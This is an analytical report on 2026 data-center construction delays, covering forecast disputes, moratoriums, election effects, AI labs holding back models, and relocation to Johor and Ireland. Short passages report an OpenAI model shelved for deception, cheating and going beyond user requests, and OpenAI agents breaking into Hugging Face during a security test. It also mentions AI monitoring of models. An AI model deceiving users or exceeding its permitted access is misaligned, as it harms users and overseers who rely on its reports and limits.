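In February 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 data centers, totaling 16 GW, that developers worldwide planned to finish that year. It expected 30% to 50% of them to be late, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar 2026). Latitude Media reported that only 5 GW was under construction and that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so the remaining 11 GW could open on time only if developers worked much faster than usual.

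Sightline expected more new capacity in 2026 than in 2025, when it counted nearly 6 GW, a record. Its figures for the United States attracted more attention. According to a Tom's Hardware report reposted by Slashdot, about 12 GW was due to open there in 2026, but only a third of it was under construction. Other news stories then claimed that half of the country's data centers faced delay or cancellation. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated a version of the claim as late as July.

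Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list leaves out much of what companies are building. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use, excluding projects by outside developers. They suspect that Sightline mainly tracks large public announcements, which would make delays look more common than they are across the industry.

They also argue that many of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026:

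- Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images showed no sign of work, and the company's website had little on it except a contact button.
- APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, with a first phase due early in 2026. It was still looking for a developer and customers at the time.
- Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW Texas campus in 2026. Some public estimates treated the full 1.2 GW as due that year.

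The same problem is much larger in grid-connection queues. By April 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was reviewing requests for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centers. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the projects behind 311 GW of the data-center requests to go ahead. Canceling one of those requests removes a project from the pipeline without reducing construction.

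The criticism of Sightline's list is persuasive. Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree about how much is being built as well as how much of it is late. SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 21 GW in 2026, compared with Sightline's 12 GW. If 6 GW of Sightline's projects slipped, that would be half of its American total, but SemiAnalysis might never have expected those projects to open that year.

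SemiAnalysis' other, weaker defense is that over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for hyperscalers' own North American data centers and by less than 5% for space they rent from developers. But a forecast can be stable and still be wrong. Some delays have clearly affected large companies. Microsoft, for example, cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies delivered late.

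The best evidence on delays is Sightline's count for 2025, in which 26% of 110 projects missed their opening dates. This figure is observed, but it depends on the same list of projects as Sightline's forecast for 2026. The share of late projects would have to rise in 2026 to reach even the bottom of the forecast range, and a final count will not be available until the year is over.

### Opposition or a shortage?

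Sightline attributes the expected delays to scarce power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment, so its 30% to 50% estimate doesn't measure the effect of opposition alone. The causes differed among three projects that Knuhtsen and colleagues examined.

In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 25 MW by July 2025, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. By mid-December, only about 25 MW had power. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building. But the project was late mainly because the original schedule was so ambitious. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that finishing the first 50 MW in 10 or 11 months was still very fast. They don't mention local opposition as a cause of the delay.

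Core Scientific planned to provide CoreWeave with 250 MW by the end of 2025 at its sites, including a campus in Denton, Texas. At Denton, the company reported permitting difficulties, bad weather and construction delays, and a redesign of Nvidia's equipment forced changes to the buildings. Satellite images from late October showed several buildings without cooling units.

The most complicated case is Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029, for these reasons:

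1. Oracle planned to run the campus on two gas-powered plants and applied for a separate air permit for each. It proposed to keep each one's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply.
2. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.
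3. In April, Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, so the campus still depended on a new pipeline.
4. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal staff objected that it lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office, and in May they began a full review of alternative routes.

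Assigning that delay to a single cause would be arbitrary. Opponents slowed the permits, but the original plan also relied on scarce gas turbines, and regulators might have objected to the emissions even without protests. With enough power from the grid, Oracle might not have needed the gas plants or the pipeline. It would be reasonable to classify Project Jupiter's delay either as a victory for opponents, as Data Center Watch might, or as the result of a power shortage, as an engineer might.

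Physical shortages are enough to delay many projects even when nobody opposes them. In several metropolitan areas, a new grid connection takes seven to ten years. One part used in large transformers takes three to five years to arrive, and GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out most of their main product lines for three or four years. New equipment factories can take two or three years to build. Electrical equipment accounts for less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one missing component can stop the project.

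Builders also struggle to find workers. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) describe workers who don't show up, suppliers who deliver late and difficulty raising money. They think processors and memory chips could become the main limit on AI computing in 2027 or 2028, ahead of buildings and power.

When equipment is scarcer than sites, a blocked project may not reduce total construction. If a county refuses a data center whose developer has already ordered transformers, the manufacturer can sell them to the next buyer in a queue three or four years long, and the country still gets just as many data centers. Most canceled projects never ordered equipment, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so their cancellation doesn't free a place in the queue.

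Shortages can also make government restrictions more damaging. SemiAnalysis expects well over half of new American data centers to generate their own power from 2028, because the grid isn't expanding quickly enough. Gas plants need air permits, which a state can freeze. Developers could once have avoided a freeze by connecting to the grid, but they may no longer have that option.

### Why 2028 is more exposed than 2027

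Most of the American data centers due in 2027 are already under construction. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW of capacity to open that year in the 20 states with the most construction, and builders had started roughly three-quarters of it by November 2026. Projects under construction usually have their main permits, so a pause on new applications comes too late to affect them.

Satellite images support the forecast of a large increase. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified 40 campuses totaling more than 24 GW that were in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Most were over half finished and already had outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed that only about 25 GW would open worldwide that year, while SemiAnalysis forecast 43 GW and later 50 GW. Those 40 campuses alone would nearly reach Gerstner's total, so his guess looks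 too low unless many of them fail to open on time.

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW of data-center capacity in 2028. Builders had not started most of it by November 2026. If construction takes 12 to 18 months, a data center due in June 2028 has to break ground between December 2026 and June 2027. New governors take office and legislatures debate new restrictions during those months.

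Developers chose the sites for data centers opening in 2027, and obtained most of the approvals, before the number of moratoriums surged. Record openings that year would therefore be weak evidence on whether opposition is holding back construction. Restrictions adopted in 2026 should mainly affect openings in 2028 and later. Construction starts in 2027 will give an earlier indication.

In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the research firm Rystad Energy also treats distant plans as less certain. It expects about two-thirds of the American capacity announced for 2027–28 to open on schedule, but only about a quarter of that announced for 2029–30. Many of the later projects presumably have no tenant, power connection or financing yet.

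Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 differ by far more than the amount that moratoriums have delayed. SemiAnalysis expects about 100 GW of new American capacity over the two years, while Rystad expects 72 GW. If the country added 80 GW, it would fall about 20 GW short of SemiAnalysis' forecast but exceed Rystad's by 8 GW. Comparing actual construction with a forecast therefore can't isolate an effect of 2 or 3 GW.

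### What the November elections changed

Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues estimated how much capacity was planned for 2028 in states that would elect a governor who favored a pause. The estimate was 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate won every race, mainly because both candidates in Ohio and Oregon supported a pause, and about 30 GW if a candidate who wanted a pause won every race that had one.

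The election results put the exposed capacity near the top of that range. Gina Hinojosa won in Texas after promising a moratorium, and the state accounts for close to 30% of the capacity planned for 2028, or about 18 GW. Adding that 18 GW to the 5.7 GW gives roughly 24 GW. Georgia also elected a governor who wants to pause new construction, which raises the figure further.

Other firms published much larger figures after the election. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) used the project tracker of the data company Cleanview and found 158.6 GW of planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 such states, but included candidates who were leading and had not yet won. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191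 GW faced new risk, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

| Source | What the figure covers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | Announced for 2027–30 in states that will have Democratic governors | 231 GW |
| Wilden | Planned capacity facing new risk after the elections | 191 GW |
| Thomas | Planned capacity in nine states where the governor backs a pause | 158.6 GW |
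| Barkin and colleagues | Due in 2028 in states where a pause supporter could win | 5.7 to about 30 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Expected delay from a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 | About 3 GW |

Only the last row is an estimate of delay. The other rows show how much capacity is in places where a new restriction might affect it, and most of that capacity could open on time or fail to open for unrelated reasons. Rystad Energy expects 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–30 to open in those years. About 19 GW of that 121 GW (16%) still needs approval.

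A promised moratorium also can't block projects until it takes effect. Republicans kept a 19–12 majority in the Texas Senate, so Hinojosa will need their help to pass the laws that would end a moratorium. Republicans also control both chambers of the legislature in Ohio, where Governor-elect Amy Acton wants a moratorium until data centers meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs. Acton has not said whether she would impose it by executive order. Thomas expects pauses to have little effect on the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide, but thinks many projects in these states that haven't started construction will face delays.

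The length of a Texas pause is uncertain too. Hinojosa has called for a moratorium until the legislature meets in January (Foxhall 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). Rystad based its 3 GW estimate on a pause lasting until new rules take effect in September. Rystad thinks stricter grid-connection terms and long-term payment commitments could have a more lasting effect than any pause, mainly by discouraging speculative projects.

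### Who sells the estimates

Most of these figures come from firms that sell research on data centers, and their customers may influence what they emphasize. Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025. It calls itself nonpartisan, but developers and investors have more reason to buy its reports if opposition looks dangerous. Its public summary also uses dramatic language, describing Maine as having come within one House vote of a statewide data-center ban, although the bill would have temporarily paused only data centers above 20 MW.

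SemiAnalysis has reasons to play down delays. Its customers include technology companies and their investors, and many of them profit from a long boom. Its article attacking Sightline's estimate also advertises its own database. In the article, SemiAnalysis dismisses competing forecasts as "vibe-coded", meaning carelessly made with AI, and cites a selection of its successful predictions as evidence that its own forecasts are better. One of these was a forecast of CoreWeave's capacity at the end of 2026, which could only be compared with CoreWeave's own guidance when the article appeared in June.

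Even so, SemiAnalysis publishes stronger evidence about individual projects than its competitors do. Its account of Project Jupiter cites dated permit applications and federal filings that anyone can look up, and it contradicts the schedule that Oracle gave investors. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial reason to find delays, because investors will pay to learn of them before companies announce them. Its national totals are harder to trust because readers would have to buy the underlying list of projects to check them.

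Cleanview and Rystad also sell data or research, and warnings about political risk can attract customers. The exposed-capacity figures are useful for deciding which states to watch, but they shouldn't count as evidence of lost construction. SemiAnalysis' October audit provides the best available estimate of how much capacity local moratoriums alone had delayed. It omits Texas, so the total for all government restrictions was probably higher.

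### What a sound estimate would need

A better estimate would compare projects in restricted areas with similar projects elsewhere. Many data centers open late or never open, even in places that welcome them, so the effect of a restriction is the difference between the two groups:

Capacity held up = capacity in restricted areas × (share open in similar unrestricted areas − share open in restricted areas)

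Researchers would also need to set the list of projects in advance. Otherwise, developers could add speculative campuses or quietly drop failed ones, and the shares would change even if construction didn't. The list should record each project's size, tenant, power supply and permits on the starting date. At least two years later, they would have to check which data centers were running and how late each had opened.

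Nobody appears to have published a study that does all of this. Sightline's count for 2025 compares planned opening dates with what happened, but it has no comparison group and doesn't separate the causes. SemiAnalysis checks permits and satellite images but relies on its own judgment about when each project would have opened without a moratorium.

Miklian's study comes closest to measuring this, because it compares counties that adopted restrictions with others. If its adjusted gap of 7.9 percentage points in construction starts applied to the 21 GW in SemiAnalysis' audit, restrictions would have held up about 1.7 GW. That falls between SemiAnalysis' estimates of 1.5 and 2.3 GW, which used a different method.

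The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence. Miklian's 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3.5 GW to a small gain. The study also counts projects rather than gigawatts. It tracks construction starts rather than openings, and many projects that had not started could still open on time.

A comparison between counties can also overstate or understate the national loss. Officials may be more likely to adopt a moratorium when a developer proposes an unusually large or difficult campus, which might have been slow anywhere. If a developer moves a blocked project to a county in the comparison group, the gap between the groups overstates the loss. The comparison understates the loss when developers avoid a hostile county before announcing anything, because their plans never appear on the list of projects.

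Texas could provide a useful test because its eight-week freeze on environmental permits started and ended on known dates. Researchers could compare projects that needed a permit during the freeze with similar Texas projects that received one shortly before. Both groups would face the same grid and transformer shortage, so a difference in their opening dates would be much easier to attribute to the freeze. Many of the data centers involved should open in 2027 and 2028.

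## When a laboratory holds back a model, is less built?

Holding back models has probably not reduced data-center construction by a measurable amount so far. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026 because of safety concerns, mostly for a few weeks or months. There is no public evidence that anyone canceled or postponed a data center as a result. Customers already wanted more computing power than the two laboratories could supply, and Anthropic had promised to pay for computing years ahead. Delays could matter much more if they lasted a year or applied to every laboratory.

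### From a late release to a smaller building plan

A laboratory that releases a model late sells less than it planned. This leaves it less cash for new leases, and it may expect less from future models. Either effect leads it to order less computing power, which gives developers less reason to start new campuses.

Suppose a laboratory has annual sales of $50 billion and has finished a model that would raise them by 20%, or $10 billion a year. Holding the model back for three months costs it $2.5 billion in sales. The loss in profit may be smaller, because serving fewer customers takes fewer computers. PitchBook (2026) estimates that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic kept about 44% of its sales after paying the direct costs of its service. At that margin, the laboratory would lose $1.1 billion in profit. But if it rents its computers on fixed contracts, it saves almost nothing by serving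 fewer customers and loses nearly the full $2.5 billion in profit.

Now suppose the laboratory has signed ten-year leases that cost $20 billion a year. It owes $200 billion over the life of the leases, including $5 billion during the three-month delay, whether or not it releases the model. The developers still get their rent, so they finish the buildings.

Only new leases are at risk. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of IT load costs $8.5 billion a year, so $2.5 billion would pay for about 30 MW for ten years. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 38 GW due to open in the United States in 2027. A laboratory with savings, or investors willing to provide more money, might not cut its leases at all.

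The effect is larger if the laboratory expects to be late every year. Its equipment would then earn about 4% less than planned, and its optimal stock of equipment would fall by about 6% under the investment formula. Investors' expectations of future delays therefore matter more than the sales lost in any one delay.

### The delays of 2026

| Model | Who held it back | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
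| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | June 9, when Anthropic released a similar model |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models | US government | June 12 | July 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August 7 | Early September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Planned October debut | Never released, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Those organizations used it to secure their software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

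Anthropic's sales rose from a yearly rate of about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the end of May, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Demand strained its supply of computing, so the company secured gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and rented a large data center tied to Elon Musk's companies. The rental reportedly costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

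Anthropic's sales might have grown even faster with Mythos on general release. If general release had added 20% to the May sales rate, two months without it would have cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales. But Anthropic was already short of computers, so it probably couldn't have served all the extra customers.

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government made that decision, so it belongs with regulation rather than with laboratories' own caution. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s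 release*.

The withdrawal is still a useful test, because Anthropic lost its best products suddenly. Augment reports that Anthropic had projected second-quarter sales of $10.9 billion. Press reports quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) put its first-half sales at $16.3 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. Anthropic beat its projection by 5% or 6%, even though its best models were unavailable for the last 19 days of the quarter. However, the projection may have been cautious, and customers could still use older models.

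Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames unpopular models, problems with how Fable retained customers' data, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip. The withdrawal had ended by then, but some customers may have left because of it and not returned.

Long-term commitments continued. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a July filing in which the developer TeraWulf recorded a 20-year lease for about 401 MW of capacity in Kentucky, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028. A laboratory or developer that expected repeated interruptions to ruin the business would be unlikely to agree to those terms.

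OpenAI slowed development of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little human direction. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and released the model within days with stronger safeguards.

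Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in order to save computing power. A company that has to turn customers away loses relatively little by delaying a model for a few weeks, because its supply of computers limits its sales more than its choice of models does.

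OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than losing a major model usually would, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models, Sol and Luna, that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

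Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably does not explain OpenAI's missed sales goal, because the most recent complete quarter ended in September, before the model's planned debut. The slower work on GPT-6 Astra in August could have contributed to the miss.

After that news, Oracle's shares fell and the cost of insuring its debt reached a record. This does support one part of the chain, that disappointing sales at a laboratory, whatever their cause, can quickly make borrowing more expensive for the company that builds for it.

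Neither laboratory had publicly traded shares when it held back a model, so the effect of the delays can't be tested directly with share prices. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. No one has published an estimate of any sales lost or computing orders canceled as a result.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic published a prospectus stating that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The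 directors therefore have legal room to accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

How much they would accept is less clear. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow the most advanced AI development alone, and it expects to fall behind its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, and argues that a new version dropped that commitment in February 2026. The post is openly hostile to the company, but it is consistent with Mowshowitz's account.

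Anthropic's contracts for computing give it another reason to avoid long delays. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, and an article quoted by Tsai puts them at nearly a trillion. Spread over ten years, $800 billion would be $80 billion a year. Anthropic sold about $17 billion of services in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so on that schedule its sales would have to grow just to pay for the computing it has already promised to buy. Augment reports that Anthropic warned investors it might not stay profitable as these payments came due.

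Anthropic can easily afford a short delay. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that the company held $112 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of June, and another $19 billion in short-term investments. A loss of $2.5 billion would be about 2% of that. Despite the warnings, the company's share sale in November was the largest on record, with investors buying about $81 billion of shares, the Associated Press reported.

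A long delay would be much harder to absorb. Kedrosky notes that about 80% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. They can cut their spending at any time, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers. Fixed contracts with suppliers therefore protect construction from a short delay, but they could turn a long one into a financial crisis.

### What happens to the computers and the customers

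A laboratory that holds back a model can use the computers set aside for it to serve an older model, train the next one, or let its own staff use the new model for research. Suppose the laboratory in the example had set aside computers that cost it $1 billion over the three months of the delay. If it can use them to sell $1.5 billion of an older model to customers who had been waiting, its lost sales fall from $2.5 billion to $1 billion.

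Reuse is harder when the problem is security. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

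Some work resumed quickly, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research. But in mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for computers that met the new security standard. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of its computers may have stood idle, though others ran smaller training jobs and tests.

Reusing computers helps laboratories more than it helps data-center builders. If OpenAI could move computers from a paused training run to its paying customers, it would keep more of its sales but need fewer new computers to serve them. Its orders for new capacity could then slow even if its accounts looked healthy.

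Safety measures also use computing power. OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor its advanced models for dangerous behavior, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If a laboratory monitored all its work this way, it would need 120 computers to do what 100 did before, and the higher cost would lead it to do less work. In the investment formula, the useful work it could profitably support would fall by 24%. But each unit of work would need a fifth more computers, so its total stock of computers would fall by only about 9%.

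Customers can also move to a rival. A new model usually takes some of its sales from other companies, so a delay leaves some customers with their existing supplier. If the invented laboratory's new model would have taken four-fifths of its sales from rivals, in line with Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data, a delay that reduced the laboratory's sales by $2.5 billion would reduce the industry's by only $0.5 billion. Rivals would keep the other $2 billion, along with the computers needed to earn it.

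Competition also makes a laboratory less willing to delay a release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, but it could then release a model it had been holding back.

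### When caution protects construction

A delay could increase construction in the long run if it prevents an accident that would have led to harsher rules. Suppose an accident would halve the invented laboratory's sales for a year, a loss of $25 billion. A delay that costs $2.5 billion in sales is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 10 percentage points.

An accident at one laboratory may also lead to rules for all of them. If an accident would cost each of four equal-sized laboratories $25 billion, the delay benefits the industry as a whole when it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 2.5 percentage points. The laboratory that waits pays the full cost of the delay but gets only a quarter of the benefit, so it will tend to release models earlier than is best even for the industry.

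*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem with less serious failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice. In the paper's model, one company provides an AI system to several competing businesses, and both the provider and the businesses can pay to make it safer. The provider may spend too little, because it can't charge the businesses for all the benefit they receive.

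The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that accidents can be more disruptive than planned delays. It led OpenAI to halt work across its research computers at short notice, whereas shelving GPT-6.1 Astra affected one product. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says AI failures could also have consequences such as lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. Nobody knows how much a delay of a few months reduces the chance of such failures, so it's impossible to say whether the delays of 2026 protected more construction than they discouraged.

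### Long, shared or compulsory delays

A delay costs a laboratory more if it also pushes back all its later models. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic needs $345 billion to $450 billion of sales in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation it had before its public offering. Sales would have to grow roughly 50% to 60% a year from their rate in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic reached each stage of that growth three months late, its 2030 sales would be about 10% lower, or $35 billion to $50 billion. It would also need about 10% less computing at any given time, though it would still reach each planned level three months later.

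Delays have mattered so little mainly because customers could switch to a rival's newer model. They couldn't do that if all the leading laboratories paused together. A shared pause would also change what investors expect. In Wachter and Wachter's example, the optimal stock of capital would fall by 44% if a law convinced investors that the productivity jump could not happen that year.

Actual construction would fall by much less in the first year. Most of the data centers due in 2027 are already being built, and a campus started during a one-year pause would probably open after it ended. Companies would cut back sharply only if they expected the pause to last longer or lawmakers to keep extending it.

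Both laboratories are more open to slowing down together than alone. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rivals, according to Siddiqui. At the end of that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It has since proposed that developers prove their safeguards at a series of agreed capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a company would pass it.

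OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to support such coordination by changing companies' incentives and helping to monitor them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic considers most measures to slow development pointless unless the whole industry adopts them. Holding these positions requires little of either company while no shared rule exists, and either might object to a threshold that stopped its own next model.

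Current law requires much less. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures to manage AI risk were voluntary, although a few governments had begun to make some compulsory. When tests in 2025 couldn't rule out that new models might help people make biological weapons, several companies released the models with extra safeguards instead of withholding them. A law that followed the same approach would raise costs but probably wouldn't delay releases for long. Tsoy finds that strict minimum standards make AI safer but reduce profits, and could slow AI adoption or drive a provider out of the market.

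The effect on builders would also depend on what a law restricted. If it delayed releases but allowed training, laboratories would still need computers to develop new models, and could keep selling the old ones. If it stopped training, they could use those computers to serve customers and might not need more for some time. A ban on large training runs could therefore reduce orders for new data centers even while AI companies' sales were still rising.

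## Does blocked construction disappear or move?

Most data-center construction that governments block probably moves elsewhere, but the move can take years. When Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor had almost none. By mid-2026, Johor had more than 1 GW of capacity. Ireland's limits on grid connections slowed growth around Dublin while technology companies announced large projects in Spain. Both cases overlapped with a worldwide boom, so companies would have built some of the new capacity anyway.

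### A local loss and a global one

Displacement occurs when a project blocked in one place is built in another. Although the place that blocks a project loses all of it, the country loses only the projects that move abroad or never open, plus the time it takes to relocate the rest.

Suppose American governments block 10 GW of capacity that was due to open at the start of 2028. Developers open 7 GW of it elsewhere a year later, including 3 GW abroad, and another 1 GW two years after that. They abandon the remaining 2 GW.

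| Year | Rebuilt so far | Missing from the original places | Missing from the United States | Missing from the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2029 | 7 GW | 10 GW | 6 GW | 3 GW |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 10 GW | 6 GW | 3 GW |
| 2031 and later | 8 GW | 10 GW | 5 GW | 2 GW |

The permanent loss is 2 GW for the world and 5 GW for the United States. From 2028 through 2032, the world loses 20 gigawatt-years of computing, half from delays and half from the 2 GW that developers abandon. Treating the full 10 GW as lost for those five years would give a loss of 50 gigawatt-years.

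The table assumes that relocated projects don't crowd out others. If 2 GW of relocated projects took grid connections that other data centers would have used, the permanent worldwide loss would be 4 GW. A list of relocated projects would be the same whether or not this happened.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore approved 768 MW of data centers on state land in the five years before its pause, up from 307 MW in the previous five, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The government then stopped releasing state land for data centers and halted new development on state land that companies already held.

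The pause ended in 2022, but Singapore has approved little since. It awarded 80 MW in July 2023, according to Capacity Media's *Singapore to free up 300MW for data centres*. In August 2026, it provisionally awarded another 200 MW to four companies, chosen from more than 20 proposals. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) lists the winners.

| Year | Singapore | Johor |
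|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | About 1,000 MW | About 10 MW |
| 2024 | About 1,400 MW | 397 MW |
| 2026 | More than 1,400 MW | 1,110 MW |

Singapore's 2021 figure comes from the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), and its latest comes from MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry. The 2021 figure measures IT load, but MDDI doesn't say whether its figure does, so part of the increase may come from a change of definition. The rest probably comes from projects the government approved before the pause.

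Johor's starting figure comes from Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green*, and its 2024 figure comes from AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). The 2026 figure, from Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026), measures IT load. In a July 2026 Reuters report, Jim and Azhar called Johor the overwhelming beneficiary of the pause and put the gain at $35 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba invested there.

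At its earlier pace, Singapore would have approved about 154 MW a year. Allowing two years for construction, the missing approvals would have added around 540 MW by the end of 2024. Johor had only 397 MW by then, so even if all of its growth came from Singapore, it had not fully replaced the missing capacity. By mid-2026, the missing capacity would have been about 690 MW, after subtracting the 80 MW award, and Johor had far more than that.

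On this rough estimate, the region took more than five years to make up the loss and then exceeded it. But Singapore might not have kept up its earlier pace anyway, because it was running short of land and power. AMRO lists other attractions of Johor, including cheap electricity, generous tax allowances, nearby undersea cables and Malaysia's position as neutral ground for American and Chinese companies. AI companies' demand for computing also surged just as the pause ended.

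Capacity figures also overstate how much computing moved. Malaysian data centers were drawing 603 MW in June 2025, or 47% of the maximum demand they had declared, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*.

### Ireland's limits on grid connections

In November 2021, Ireland's utility regulator told grid operators to connect a data center only if this fit the needs of the electricity system. The regulator denied that this was a moratorium, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes it as one in practice. The grid operator halted new data centers near Dublin until 2028, according to The Independent's *Ireland wanted to build data centres for the AI boom*.

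Electricity use kept rising anyway. Figures from Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, show how slowly the limits took effect:

| Year | Electricity used by data centers | Growth from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 10% |

Average demand rose from about 460 MW in 2021 to 875 MW in 2025, most likely because companies with existing connections kept adding computers. Growth took about two years to slow clearly, which is another reason not to judge the American restrictions of 2026 by what opens in 2027.

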